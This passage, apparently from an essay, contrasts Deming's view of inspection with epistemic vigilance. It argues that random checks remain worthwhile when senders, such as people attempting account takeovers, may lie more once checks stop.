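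A worker also has less need for vigilance when earlier steps are done better. Some philosophers make a similar objection to the account by Sperber and his co-authors, arguing that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and only to a small extent because listeners are vigilant.

Calculations like Deming's assume that a supplier's error rate doesn't depend on whether anyone inspects, so they fail when the sender wants to deceive. A user who wants to take over someone else's account, for example, will lie more often if support agents never ask for a code. A low rate of false requests is therefore no reason to stop checking, because the rate may rise once the checks stop. Checking a random share of inputs, which is never worthwhile in Deming's factory, can make sense here because it discourages deception in the inputs that nobody checks.
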